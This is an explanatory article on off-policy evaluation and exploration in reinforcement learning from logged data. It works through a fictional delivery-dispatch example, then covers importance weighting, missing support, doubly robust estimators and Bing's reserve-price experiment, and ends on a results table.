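# Exploration in logged-data reinforcement learning: narrow behaviour policies and the cost of randomised traffic

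## What does a system learn when it trains on its own logs?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from the measured consequences of earlier ones. Companies use it, or simpler related methods, to rank videos, bid in ad auctions, match couriers to orders and decide which customers get a discount. These systems run all day and log what they did and what happened next. The log is large and costs little to keep, so engineers want to train the next version on it. But that log comes from the current version, which does nearly the same thing every time.

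A fictional food-delivery service uses dispatch software to assign waiting orders to couriers in rounds. Before each round, the software sets a multiplier on the importance of speed to 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. A high value favours sending each order out at once with its own courier. A low value favours batching, which means giving one courier several nearby orders; this saves courier time but may keep a customer waiting. The live system's default value, called the production setting, is 1.0. The service uses it in 96% of decisions, and a random draw picks each of the other four values in 1%. The percentages are also invented, but *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a real multiplier with the same five values at the delivery company DoorDash.

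### The parts of a logged decision

The context is the information the system has when it makes a decision. For the delivery service, this might be the hour, the number of waiting orders and the number of free couriers. Researchers call it the state when earlier decisions may have influenced it. The action is the option the system takes, here one of the five values. The reward is a number that scores the outcome, and somebody has to decide what goes into it. The delivery service could use the negative of the average delivery time, plus some credit for courier minutes saved. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, write the resulting data as a series of triples, with one state, action and reward for each decision time.

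A policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given context. The rule may involve chance, so it is usually written as π(a | x), the probability of taking action a in context x. In each context, a deterministic policy gives one action probability 1 and the others probability 0.

The behaviour policy, also called the logging policy, chose the actions in the log. The target policy is the new one that engineers want to evaluate or learn. In the example, the behaviour policy is the rule that picks 1.0 in 96% of cases, and a target policy might be "use 1.2 at dinner time when more than thirty orders are waiting, otherwise 1.0". The propensity of a logged action is the probability with which the behaviour policy chose it in its context. It is 0.96 for a record with the multiplier at 1.0 and 0.01 for a record at 1.2. The same quantity is used in medical statistics, where, as Rawat (2026) points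 out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, it corresponds to the probability that a patient with a given history receives a given treatment.

It matters that the uncommon values come from a random draw. If a manager had instead set the multiplier to 1.2 by hand on stormy evenings, the log would contain plenty of records at 1.2, but the storm might have caused the slow deliveries in those records, and an analyst without weather data could not separate its effect from the multiplier's. Rawat warns that trying more actions does not by itself remove this kind of confounding. Drawing the action at random, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded context, does remove it in the one-decision setting that *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies.

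### One decision or a sequence of them

The simplest model of such a system is the contextual bandit. The system sees a context, takes an action and collects a reward, and its action doesn't affect which context comes next. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses online advertising as the example. The context is the web page a visitor is looking at, and the action is the choice of ad. The ad affects whether the visitor clicks, but the model assumes it doesn't affect which page comes next.

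Full reinforcement learning drops that assumption. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes it as a sequence of contextual bandits whose contexts depend on earlier states and actions. Dispatch clearly has this dependence. If a multiplier of 1.2 sends four couriers out with one order each, those four are unavailable for the next rush of orders, and a score for the first round alone would not count their absence.

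So in a sequential problem the learner tries to maximise the return, a sum of rewards over time in which later rewards usually count for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Gazi and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the process continues for one more step. Under this interpretation, the learner looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) decisions, or about 100 when γ is 0.99.

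The choice of model is partly a matter of convenience. A film recommender can be modelled as a contextual bandit if one ignores that viewers' tastes change as they explore the catalogue, and Rawat calls the bandit version "a modeling choice, not a fact about the world". The delivery service can be modelled the same way. Treating each round as a separate decision is obviously inaccurate, but it is good enough for seeing what a log contains and what it lacks.

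### Training on a log and checking the result

In online learning, the policy acts, the learner updates the policy from the outcome, and the updated policy acts again. "Online" means that the learner generates new experience as it trains, not that it uses the internet or runs quickly. In research, this mostly happens in a simulator, where bad decisions harm nobody.

Some online methods also reuse old data. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these from strictly offline methods. A classic off-policy algorithm trains on stored experience from all its earlier versions and keeps adding new experience to the store. In offline reinforcement learning, engineers give the algorithm a fixed log collected by some behaviour policy, train a policy for sequences of decisions to completion, and only then let it act. If the finished policy is wrong about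 the effect of the multiplier 1.2, the algorithm could not have corrected the error by trying 1.2 during training.

It is therefore important to check a policy before launch. Off-policy evaluation uses data that another policy collected to estimate how much reward a target policy would earn, without deploying the target policy. In an A/B test, the operator does deploy it, randomly assigning users, regions or blocks of time to either the current policy or the target policy and comparing the average outcomes. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, explain that practitioners rely on A/B tests because judging a policy directly requires outcomes of the actions it would take, which an A/B test collects. But each policy tested uses up live traffic and time, and a bad one gives some users worse service during the test.

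Operators therefore tend to follow a fixed order, which Qin, Zhang and colleagues describe in *NeoRL* as offline training, offline validation and then an online test. They note that a team may train many policies but can usually deploy only one or two. According to Rawat, a pricing project at Tmall, the Chinese shopping site, roughly followed this order. The team had no accurate simulator of shoppers. It trained a policy on prices set by human specialists, checked it against held-out transactions, and then ran field experiments of 15 to 30 days on live traffic.

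An A/B test is also a limited source of new data. If the delivery service tests the policy that uses 1.2 at busy dinner times, it gets good data on 1.2 at those times but learns nothing new about 0.8, or about 1.2 at lunch.

### The feedback loop

In ordinary supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, so a photograph labelled "cat" also shows that "dog" and "horse" are wrong. A decision log records only the outcome of the action taken. For an order that went out with the multiplier at 1.0 and arrived after 34 minutes, the log has no entry for how long it would have taken at 1.2. Swaminathan and Joachims call this "bandit feedback" and describe the resulting data as biased and incomplete. The log over-represents the actions that the old system favoured and lacks the outcomes of the alternatives. A new policy must act differently somewhere to do better than the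 old system, so learning it means answering what Levine and colleagues call "what if" questions about events that did not happen.

This problem gets worse with repeated rounds of training, because each new policy produces the log used to train the next one. Suppose the delivery service trains on 100,000 decisions, of which about 96,000 used 1.0 and about 1,000 used each other value. If the contexts fall into fifty equally common kinds, one of which is a rainy dinner hour with few couriers, the log contains about 1,920 records at 1.0 for that kind and about 20 at 1.2.

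Suppose 1.2 is actually the better setting for rainy dinner hours, but several of the 20 orders were affected by a closed road. The trained model scores 1.2 too low, and the new policy stays with 1.0. If the engineers also switch off the random draw because the question now seems settled, the next log will contain no rainy dinner hours at 1.2, so the mistake can last indefinitely.

Retraining tends to correct the opposite mistake. If luck had made 1.2 look too good, the new policy would have used it in the rain, and the next log would have contained many disappointing deliveries. So a system that retrains on its own choices will usually correct an overestimate of an option's value but may never correct an underestimate. This explains why *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to that field, describes production systems as getting stuck in their own assumptions while the value of the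 options they never show remains unknown.

In recommender systems, a second loop may run through the users, whereas the delivery example doesn't require customers to change their habits. Users can respond only to the items they see, and the system trains on those responses. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, a Google study of a short-video platform, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) write that this confines users to an ever narrower set of content and leaves much of the rest undiscovered.

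How far this holds for individual users is less clear. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop whose recommenders retrain periodically on simulated purchases. With most of the recommenders, purchases overall became more concentrated on a small set of items, while each shopper bought a wider range of items. Because the shop is simulated, this result does not establish what happens to real viewers of short videos. For a learner that trains on the log, however, the concentration across all users causes the difficulty, because a few items then account for most of the records whether or not any one person's taste has narrowed.

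### Why operators vary their decisions so little

Operators have reasons to avoid the simple remedy, which is to vary the actions more. Qin and colleagues built NeoRL, a set of standard tasks for comparing offline algorithms, because they thought existing test data contained far more random experimentation than a working business would allow. They describe the policies behind real logs as "conservative and near deterministic", since exploratory actions would harm the system or lower its utility, and they say the resulting data have "a very narrow distribution". A recommender, for example, shows its most relevant items and hardly ever tries irrelevant ones. "Conservative" in their sense means keeping to the working policy, which need not be good and can be a neural network or a rule somebody wrote by hand years ago.

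This account draws on first-hand experience of projects in recommendation, sales promotion and industrial control, not on a survey of firms. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Sony, give a similar picture of large ranking systems in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*. They report that such systems often run with no randomness, because choosing at random among a huge number of possible actions is inefficient and risky. In a catalogue of a million songs, for example, almost any song picked at random is one that the listener does not want.

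When decisions affect people, a single bad one can also have lasting effects. Gazi and colleagues list harm, burden and disengagement as the risks that limit exploration. Their main examples are health apps that choose when to send someone a prompt. A person who gets too many badly chosen prompts may delete the app, and the operator then loses the chance to help them and to collect more data from them.

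The benefits of exploration are also hard to measure. Su and colleagues observe that recommending less certain content often lowers engagement in the short term, while the benefits take a long time to appear. Ordinary A/B tests of exploration therefore often come out neutral or negative. A manager who relies on these results has a good reason to turn exploration off, even if the company would be better off in a year with it on.

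Offline algorithms cannot make this choice for the operator. Levine and colleagues state that exploration lies outside the scope of the algorithm, and for the rest of their tutorial they assume that the data cover the high-reward possibilities well enough. That is a large assumption in a live service, and whoever sets the behaviour policy determines whether it holds. The policy also serves real users while it collects the data, so firms want its results to stay close to those of the normal production system, as Douglas and colleagues note.

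The delivery service could raise each of its four uncommon values (0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2) from 1% of decisions to 5%. Out of 100,000 decisions, it would then have 5,000 records at each of these values instead of 1,000. It would also make 20,000 decisions away from its production setting instead of 4,000, and some of those would mean a late dinner for a customer or a wasted trip for a courier. The operator has to weigh this harm to customers and couriers against coverage, which is how well the log includes the situations and actions that a new policy would produce.

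## Why do logs say so little about settings far from the production one?

An analyst can evaluate a target policy from a log in two basic ways. The first gives extra weight to the few records in which the behaviour policy acted as the target policy would. The second fits a model to all the records and uses it to predict the missing outcomes. Both work near the production setting. Far from it, the first has few or no records to weight, and the second relies on an assumption that the analyst cannot test with the log.

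### Reweighting the logged outcomes

Write r(x, a) for the average reward of action a in context x. The value of a target policy π is the average, over contexts, of

Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a).

The behaviour policy π₀ chose the actions with other probabilities, so a plain average of the logged rewards estimates the value of π₀ instead. To correct for this, the analyst multiplies each logged reward by its importance weight, w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x), which is the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by its propensity. The inverse propensity estimator is the average of the weighted rewards:

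V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

In a given context x, action a appears in the log with probability π₀(a | x) and then contributes w × r(x, a) on average. The propensity cancels, so the action's expected contribution is π₀ × (π / π₀) × r = π × r. Summing these contributions over all actions gives the value of the target policy. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many possible logs.

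The cancellation works only for actions with a propensity above zero, and the set of these actions in a given context is called the support. An action outside the support never enters the log, so it adds nothing to the sum, whatever its reward. The estimator is therefore guaranteed to be unbiased only with full support, which means that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) show in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that without full support, the estimate falls short by exactly the average reward that the target policy would earn from unsupported actions.

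Suppose the delivery service has a million records and wants to evaluate the policy "always 1.2". About 990,000 records have other values and get weight 0, because the target policy would never choose those values. The estimate uses only the remaining 10,000 or so, each with weight 1/0.01 = 100.

The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of unweighted records that would give about the same precision. The usual formula is (Σw)² / Σw², and *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that this is roughly n divided by the mean squared weight. Here the mean squared weight is 0.01 × 100² = 100, so a million weighted records give about the same precision as 10,000 unweighted ones.

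That is still a lot of data for one average. If delivery times average 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, the mean of 10,000 records at 1.2 has a standard error of 0.1 minutes. The plain estimator has a larger standard error, about 0.3 minutes, because the number of records at 1.2 also varies by chance by about 1%, which moves the 30-minute estimate by 1%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n removes most of the extra error.

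It is harder to work out when the service should use 1.2. With fifty equally common kinds of context, the rainy dinner hour has about 200 records at 1.2 and a standard error of 0.7 minutes, so a real gain of half a minute could not be distinguished from noise.

If the service never tried 1.2, more data doesn't help, because the log would be the same whether 1.2 saves five minutes or adds ten. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) states that such data "contain no information about the reward from actions never chosen". Any estimate for 1.2 must therefore rely on a further assumption.

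### A setting that can take any value

Many production parameters are continuous. Suppose the service draws each round's multiplier from a normal distribution with mean 1.0 and standard deviation s, and the target policy uses the same distribution shifted upwards by d. Every value could appear in the logs, so support is full, but the two distributions can still overlap very little. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from missing support.

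Let z be the distance of a logged value above 1.0, in standard deviations, and let δ = d/s. Dividing one normal density by the other gives the weight

w = exp(δz − δ²/2).

For a standard normal z, the average of exp(tz) is exp(t²/2). The mean squared weight is therefore the average of exp(2δz − δ²), which is exp(2δ² − δ²) = exp(d²/s²). *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) uses the same yardstick for effective size, the number of records divided by the mean squared weight, and it gives these figures:

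| Shift of the target policy | Mean squared weight | Effective size of a million records |
|---|---|---|
| One setting, by s | 2.7 | 368,000 |
| One setting, by 2s | 55 | 18,000 |
| One setting, by 3s | 8,100 | 120 |
| Ten settings, each by s | 22,000 | 45 |

The record counts help explain the drop at 3s. The target policy would make half its decisions more than 3s above the production setting, where the log has about 1,350 records. It would make 16% of its decisions, some 160,000, more than 4s above, where the log has only about 32 records to represent them. If s is 0.02, a shift of 3s only moves the multiplier from 1.00 to 1.06.

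The last row matters because dispatch software has many settings. If they vary independently, their weights multiply and so do their mean squared weights, which gives a mean squared weight of e¹⁰ for ten changes. Changes that are harmless alone can therefore leave almost no usable data when combined. Chen and colleagues derive the same product rule for successive steps in time, so the loss also compounds over a sequence of decisions.

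Effective sample size is a pessimistic measure. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that squaring the weights lets a few rare, very large ones dominate the result. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that the number of records both necessary and sufficient is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For the shifted normal this is exp(d²/2s²), or about 90 records at 3s instead of 8,100. This only halves the exponent, so the requirement still reaches 66 million at 6s.

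### Fitting a model and extrapolating

The second approach uses no weights. The analyst fits a model r̂(x, a) of the reward and averages its predictions for the actions the target policy would choose. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) call this the direct method in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*.

The simplest model is a straight line relating delivery time to the multiplier. If individual delivery times scatter around the line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is

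σ / (s√n).

Halving the spread s of the logged settings doubles this error, and offsetting that takes four times as many records. A cautious operator who narrows the multiplier's standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.01 therefore needs four million records to get the same error that one million gave before.

Even so, the fitted line looks precise. With s = 0.02, σ = 10 minutes and a million records, the slope has a standard error of 0.5 minutes per unit, so the predicted effect of moving from 1.0 to 1.2 has a standard error of 0.1 minutes. The log is useless for estimating the same effect by reweighting, because the move is a shift of 10s and gives a mean squared weight of e¹⁰⁰. Both methods use the same records, so all the line's extra precision comes from assuming that the relationship is linear.

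That assumption could easily be wrong. Delivery times might fall as the multiplier rises to 1.1, because orders leave sooner, and then climb steeply, because single-order trips use up all the free couriers. The value 1.1 lies five standard deviations from production, and a million records would contain, on average, fewer than one above it. The line would fit the log very well but predict a saving at 1.2 where there is a delay. The reported standard error would still be 0.1 minutes, and more records of the same kind would make it smaller. A more flexible model would fit the data better inside the band, but no record constrains its shape outside. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, call accurate extrapolation of this kind a "strong and unverifiable assumption".

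The direct method has a weakness inside the band too. Dudík and colleagues note that analysts usually fit the reward model without regard to the target policy, so it may be accurate mainly for settings that policy never chooses. When 96% of records are at 1.0, a standard fit mostly minimises errors there. Both approaches get worse with a very large set of actions, such as a music catalogue. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes growing extrapolation error in reward models and extreme variance in importance weights.

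### What doubly robust estimators repair

A doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ r̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The first term is the model's average prediction for the target policy in context xᵢ. The second is the model's error on the logged action, multiplied by the importance weight. Suppose the model predicts 28 minutes at 1.2 and the true average is 30. The 10,000 records at 1.2 will average about two minutes more than predicted, and the correction adds those two minutes. If the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the target policy might take, the estimate is unbiased when either the propensities or the reward model is correct, which is why it is called doubly robust. Operators who log their own random draws know the propensities exactly.

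The correction also reduces noise, because the weight of 100 now multiplies prediction errors instead of whole delivery times of about 30 minutes. The standard error for "always 1.2" falls from about 0.3 minutes to about 0.1. It can't fall much further, because the variance formula that Dudík and colleagues derive includes the randomness of the reward divided by the propensity, and that term remains even if the model is perfect.

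"Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning" tests three estimators on nine public classification data sets, treating each guess at a label as an action and hiding the outcomes of all other guesses. The direct method was clearly biased. Inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator were not, and of those two, the doubly robust estimator had the smaller overall error. However, the simulated behaviour policy chose among all labels with equal probability, so the logs had plenty of data on every action.

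The repair fails where the log has no support. If it has no records at 1.2, the estimator has no errors to average there and returns the model's 28 minutes unchanged. The bias formula of Dudík and colleagues also implies that when the propensity is zero, the model's full error stays in the estimate.

### How learning fails when actions are missing

Learning a policy is riskier than evaluating a single one, because a learner compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest estimate. If missing support inflates the estimates for some policies, the learner tends to keep one of them.

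In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards lie between −1 and 0. A good policy has a true value of −0.1. A bad one has a true value of −0.7 and takes unsupported actions 60% of the time. If each of those actions earns −1, they account for −0.6 of its value. The inverse propensity estimator leaves that part out, so the bad policy also scores −0.1, and the learner may choose it even with unlimited data. Sachdeva and colleagues call the probability that a target policy takes an unsupported action its support divergence, which is 60% for the bad policy. In the worst case, the learner loses at least the range of rewards multiplied by the largest support divergence among the policies it considers.

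Whether the mistake makes an untried setting look too good or too bad depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If the delivery service scores each round as minus its delivery time, the untried setting of 1.2 gets a score of zero, as if every order arrived instantly, and the learner will pick it. If the score is the share of orders that arrive on time, zero is the worst possible result, and the learner will avoid 1.2.

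Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies:

- **Restrict the actions.** The new policy may never take an action that the behaviour policy could not take in that context. This removes the bias but also rules out any better action that happens to be untried. The live system must also evaluate the old policy for each decision, and after several rounds of retraining it must evaluate the whole chain of old policies.
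- **Extrapolate the reward.** The analyst fills in a value for each unsupported action. It can be the lowest possible reward, which discourages the learner from using the action, or the prediction of a regression model.
- **Restrict the policies.** The learner considers only policies whose support divergence stays below a chosen limit. It can estimate the divergence from the log because, with full support, importance weights average 1. If they average 0.9, the target policy takes unsupported actions in about 10% of decisions.

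Their first test used CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The action was a guess at the class, and the reward was 1 for a correct guess. The behaviour policy was a partly trained neural network that guessed right 57% of the time, and the researchers removed support by setting every probability below 0.01 to zero. When they trained policies on the resulting logs, restricting the policies gave 88.4% accuracy on new photographs with 43% of actions unsupported, and 84.7% with 81% unsupported. The caption of the results table calls these figures error rates, but they must be accuracies, because the selection method with access to the true answers scores highest. In a second test, built from credit-card data with eight actions, the behaviour policy's average reward was 0.71. The learned policy averaged 0.793 with full support and 0.759 with 80% of actions unsupported.

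The other methods had clearer weaknesses. Restricting the actions did poorly and gained the least from more data. Plain inverse propensity weighting got much worse when the researchers shifted the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], although this doesn't change which action is best. Doubly robust estimation and the direct method did well until the researchers hid some input features from the regression model, which made both substantially less accurate. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend restricting the policies because this method needs no regression model and was unaffected.

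A business log would probably give worse results than these. The network had learned from 35,000 labelled photographs before it produced the logs, so the guesses it gave less than a 1% chance were mostly wrong, and losing them did little harm. But a delivery service that never uses 1.2 may never have considered it. Restricting the policies would then keep the new policy near 1.0, which is safe, but the service would not learn whether 1.2 is better.

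### Later work on missing support

Felicioni, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deficient Support Using Side Information*, split the possible error of inverse propensity weighting into two parts. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error is, with probability at least 1 − η, no larger than

support divergence + √(mean squared weight / (nη)).

More records reduce the uncertainty due to noise but not the uncertainty due to insufficient exploration. Engineers working on ad placement at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, reported a separate confidence interval for each.

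Felicioni and colleagues use known features of the actions to reduce the first part. One of their estimators assumes that the reward of an untried action is a weighted sum of the rewards of tried ones, with weights that add up to 1. On logs from a fashion shop with 80 items, their estimators did better than inverse propensity weighting and regression. The assumption is plausible for a new shirt that resembles twenty others in the catalogue. It is less helpful for a dispatch multiplier, because estimating the result at 1.2 as twice the result at 1.1 minus the result at 1.0 also satisfies it, and that is the straight line again.

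Tanaka and colleagues use the chance in users' clicks as a substitute for random logging in rankings. Even if a recommender always shows a user the same list, which items the user clicks depends partly on chance. They weight each outcome by the item's probability of a click under the new ranking, divided by its probability under the old one. Their estimator is unbiased if every item the user might click under the new ranking could also get a click under the old one, and if what happens after a click depends only on the item. They tested it with viewing data from the video app Kuaishou and simulated clicks. When both rankings were fixed, it was more accurate than the standard estimators but still noticeably biased, because some items in the new ranking had no chance of a click in the old one. The dispatch service applies one multiplier per round, so it has no second source of chance like users'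 clicks.

Khan and colleagues report a range rather than a single number. If delivery always takes between 10 and 90 minutes, and a target policy uses an untried value in 10% of rounds, the range for its average delivery time is 0.1 × 80 = 8 minutes wide, even with infinite data. They narrow such ranges by assuming that an action's average outcome changes only gradually between similar contexts, so that results in dry weather limit what is plausible in rain. This requires records of the action in at least one context.

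One test used Yahoo front-page data in which the site had chosen articles at random. The researchers discarded records to imitate a policy that never showed certain articles to certain users, then evaluated policies that did. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of cases lacked support in the remaining data. A regression model overestimated the click rates, while one smoothness assumption narrowed the range of possible click rates by 73.5% to 91.5%. But the log gives only a lower limit on how sharply outcomes can change, so the analyst has to judge whether the assumption is plausible.

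Sometimes the operator only needs the difference in value between two policies. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026), which concerns the choice of software tools, shows that the log can determine this difference even if it determines neither policy's value. If both dispatch policies would use the same untried setting on the same stormy evenings, the unknown outcomes cancel. The operator can also change the target policy until the log supports it, although *DOLCE* (2025) notes that this is different from evaluating the original policy.

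In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) collect the missing data instead. Their algorithm learns about supported actions from the log and tries only unsupported ones on live decisions. They prove that this minimises the number of live trials. For the delivery service, this would mean running some real rounds at 1.2 and none just to measure 1.0 again.

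## How can an operator tell a narrow log from a small one?

When an estimate from a log is too uncertain to act on, the operator can wait for more records of the same kind or change which settings the system tries. Waiting works if the log is small, but if the log is narrow, most new records will repeat what the old ones show. An ordinary confidence interval does not distinguish a small log from a narrow one, and it can be short even when the log is far too narrow.

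Suppose an analyst keeps adding records until the estimated variance of a reweighted average falls below some tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the analyst will very probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, even though the number of records needed for an accurate estimate rises steeply with the distance between the target policy and the behaviour policy.

The sample size in the theorem is extremely large, but the same failure occurs at realistic sizes. In one example, each draw was the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the draws were reweighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small up to a million draws and was a misleading guide to the actual error. The draws with the largest weights are also the rarest, so until they appear in the sample, both the estimate and its estimated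 variance leave them out.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a paper by Léon Bottou and colleagues on ad placement at Bing, uses one confidence interval for the uncertainty from a narrow log and another for the uncertainty from a small one. The analyst first chooses a maximum weight, R, and sets every larger weight to zero. This drops the few records from poorly explored regions, whose noise would otherwise dominate the average. Bottou and colleagues got consistent results with R equal to the fifth largest weight in the log, although the theory strictly requires choosing R before seeing the data.

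The analyst then computes Ŷ, the average of the outcomes using the clipped weights. Because no weight exceeds R, standard formulas give a usable margin ε for the sampling error of Ŷ. The outer interval is Ŷ ± ε.

The remaining step is to bound what the clipping removed. The average clipped weight, Ŵ, estimates the share of the target policy's decisions that the remaining records represent, so 1 − Ŵ estimates the share that they do not. If every outcome lies between 0 and M, the missing share adds between 0 and M(1 − Ŵ) to the policy's value. This range is the inner interval. With ξ as an allowance for sampling error in Ŵ, the true value V satisfies, with high probability,

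Ŷ − ε ≤ V ≤ Ŷ + M(1 − Ŵ + ξ) + ε.

Actions that the behaviour policy never takes have no records, so they count towards the missing share. The method therefore works without full support.

A wide outer interval means the log is too small, so the operator should keep collecting data in the same way. If the inner interval is wide, the behaviour policy has not explored the relevant settings enough, and the operator should change how the policy draws them.

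Suppose the delivery service draws its multiplier from a normal distribution with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.02. It scores a round 1 if the orders arrive on time and 0 otherwise, and 80% of rounds are on time at every setting. The target policy uses the same distribution with a higher mean. With a million rounds and R at the fifth largest weight, the approximate 95% intervals, leaving out ξ, are:

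| Target policy's mean multiplier | Outer interval (percentage points) | Width of inner interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | ±0.2 | 0.03 |
| 1.04 | ±1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.06 | ±3.8 | 8 |
| 1.08 | ±7 | 34 |

At 1.08, the main problem is clearly a lack of exploration. Collecting a hundred times as many rounds would narrow the inner interval from 34 points to about 9. Doubling the standard deviation of both policies to 0.04 would narrow it to 0.8 points with no extra rounds, although more customers would then get unusual settings. More data helps here only because a normal distribution occasionally produces extreme values. If the software never drew a multiplier above 1.05, the inner interval would stay wide however many rounds the service collected.

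### The Bing reserve experiment

Bottou and colleagues tried the method on Bing's search ads. Ads in the "mainline" positions are more noticeable than those in the sidebar. An ad can appear in the mainline only if its score, the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted probability of a click, is above a minimum called the reserve. The engineers wanted to know what would happen if they scaled all the mainline reserves up or down.

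Before laying out each page in the experiment, the system multiplied the reserves by a random factor. The factor was drawn from a log-normal distribution with mean 1 and σ = 0.3, so about 95% of the draws fell between 0.52 and 1.74. The experiment ran for five weeks and recorded 22 million search result pages.

The engineers used this one log to estimate how the number of mainline ads, the number of clicks and the revenue per page would change with the average reserve. The inner intervals were narrow within the explored range and widened sharply outside it. Revenue estimates were noisier than the others because prices are high on a few very competitive searches.

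To check the estimates, the engineers ran a second bucket of traffic of equal size during the same weeks, with reserves about 18% lower. Its measured results matched the predictions closely, which is good evidence that the method works inside the explored range. But an 18% cut is only about two thirds of a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, so the check did not test predictions near the edge of that range.

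Randomising the reserves slightly but significantly increased the number of mainline ads per page relative to a control bucket without randomisation, while clicks and revenue did not differ significantly. Bottou and colleagues call the cost of the experiment affordable. But they assigned page views to buckets without regard to the user, so the same person could see both kinds of page. The comparison therefore could not detect users slowly learning to ignore ads, a risk the engineers themselves describe.

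Engineers can also use the same log to estimate the effect of reserves that depend on the search, such as a different reserve for "car insurance" than for a philosophical query. They can estimate the results under a larger or smaller σ too, which helps them decide how much to randomise next time.

### Reweighting on what the user saw

Bottou and colleagues also found a way to narrow the inner interval without new data. Users decide what to click based on the ads on the page and never see the scores or reserves behind them. If two reserves produce the same page, a click recorded under one is equally informative about the other.

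For each logged page, the engineers therefore worked out the range of multipliers that would have produced the same ads in the same positions. The new weight is the probability of this range under the target distribution divided by its probability under the logged one. Pages with no eligible ads look the same at every reserve, so they get a weight of 1. The new weights considerably widened the range of reserves for which the log gave accurate estimates of mainline ads and clicks. The price of a click depends on the scores even when the ads stay the same, so the engineers also included the prices of clicked ads in the reweighting, which gave much better revenue estimates.

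The delivery service could do something similar. Suppose that in one round, every multiplier above 1.02 would send each order out alone. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the behaviour policy draws a multiplier in this range 16% of the time, and a target policy centred on 1.06 does so 98% of the time, so every record in the range gets a weight of about 6 (98/16). Weighting by the exact multiplier would instead give a weight of 0.2 to a record at 1.02 and about 1,800 to one at 1.08.

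This works only if the analyst can rerun the dispatch software to find the range, and if the multiplier affects the outcome only through the assignments. It also doesn't help when a new setting would produce assignments that the old settings never produce.

To narrow the outer interval, an analyst comparing two policies can predict clicks from the time of day and reweight only the deviations from that prediction. This removes much of the shared noise, because clicks on Bing vary far more by hour than between two versions of the ad system. A doubly robust estimator makes the same correction.

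### A log with full coverage can still be too small

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, a log with wide coverage but too few useful records. The log comes from the online marketplace Thumbtack, which sends users one of five push notifications chosen almost uniformly at random, so no message is missing. But a deterministic policy matches the logged message only about one time in five, and the analyst can use only those records to evaluate it. With K equally likely actions, the usable share is about 1/K. Noise in the remaining records can easily hide a small improvement, and the right remedy is a larger sample.

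Careless bootstrapping can hide this too. In bootstrapping, the analyst resamples the log many times and recalculates the estimate each time. The spread of these estimates indicates the uncertainty, but their average becomes more precise merely with more resamples. Lee and colleagues warn against building an interval around that average, because such an interval can make every candidate policy look significantly better when none is. They recommend taking percentiles of the resampled estimates instead.

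A reward model can give a narrower interval because it can also learn from the records with other messages. But Lee and colleagues avoid relying on such a model alone, since the estimate would then depend on the model's assumptions.

### Testing an evaluator outside its range

Operators normally cannot measure how badly a model performs outside its data, because they have no outcomes there. ByteDance could do so on its video app Douyin by collecting a wide log and then hiding part of it from the model. The app offers users a small bonus for watching an advertisement. In *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 400 million records in which the system had randomly set each bonus within 50% of the amount the production policy proposed.

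They trained an evaluator on these records to predict whether a user accepts an offer, whether the user finishes the advertisement, and how much revenue an accepted offer brings. They then trained another evaluator only on the part of the log where bonuses stayed within 20% of the proposed amount. Their error measure for revenue adds up the absolute errors and divides them by total revenue:

| Training data | Test data | Revenue error |
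|---|---|---|
| Full ±50% band | Full band | 0.32 |
| Central ±20% | Central ±20% | 0.30 |
| Central ±20% | Outside the central log | 0.99 |
| Central ±20% | Full band | 0.61 |

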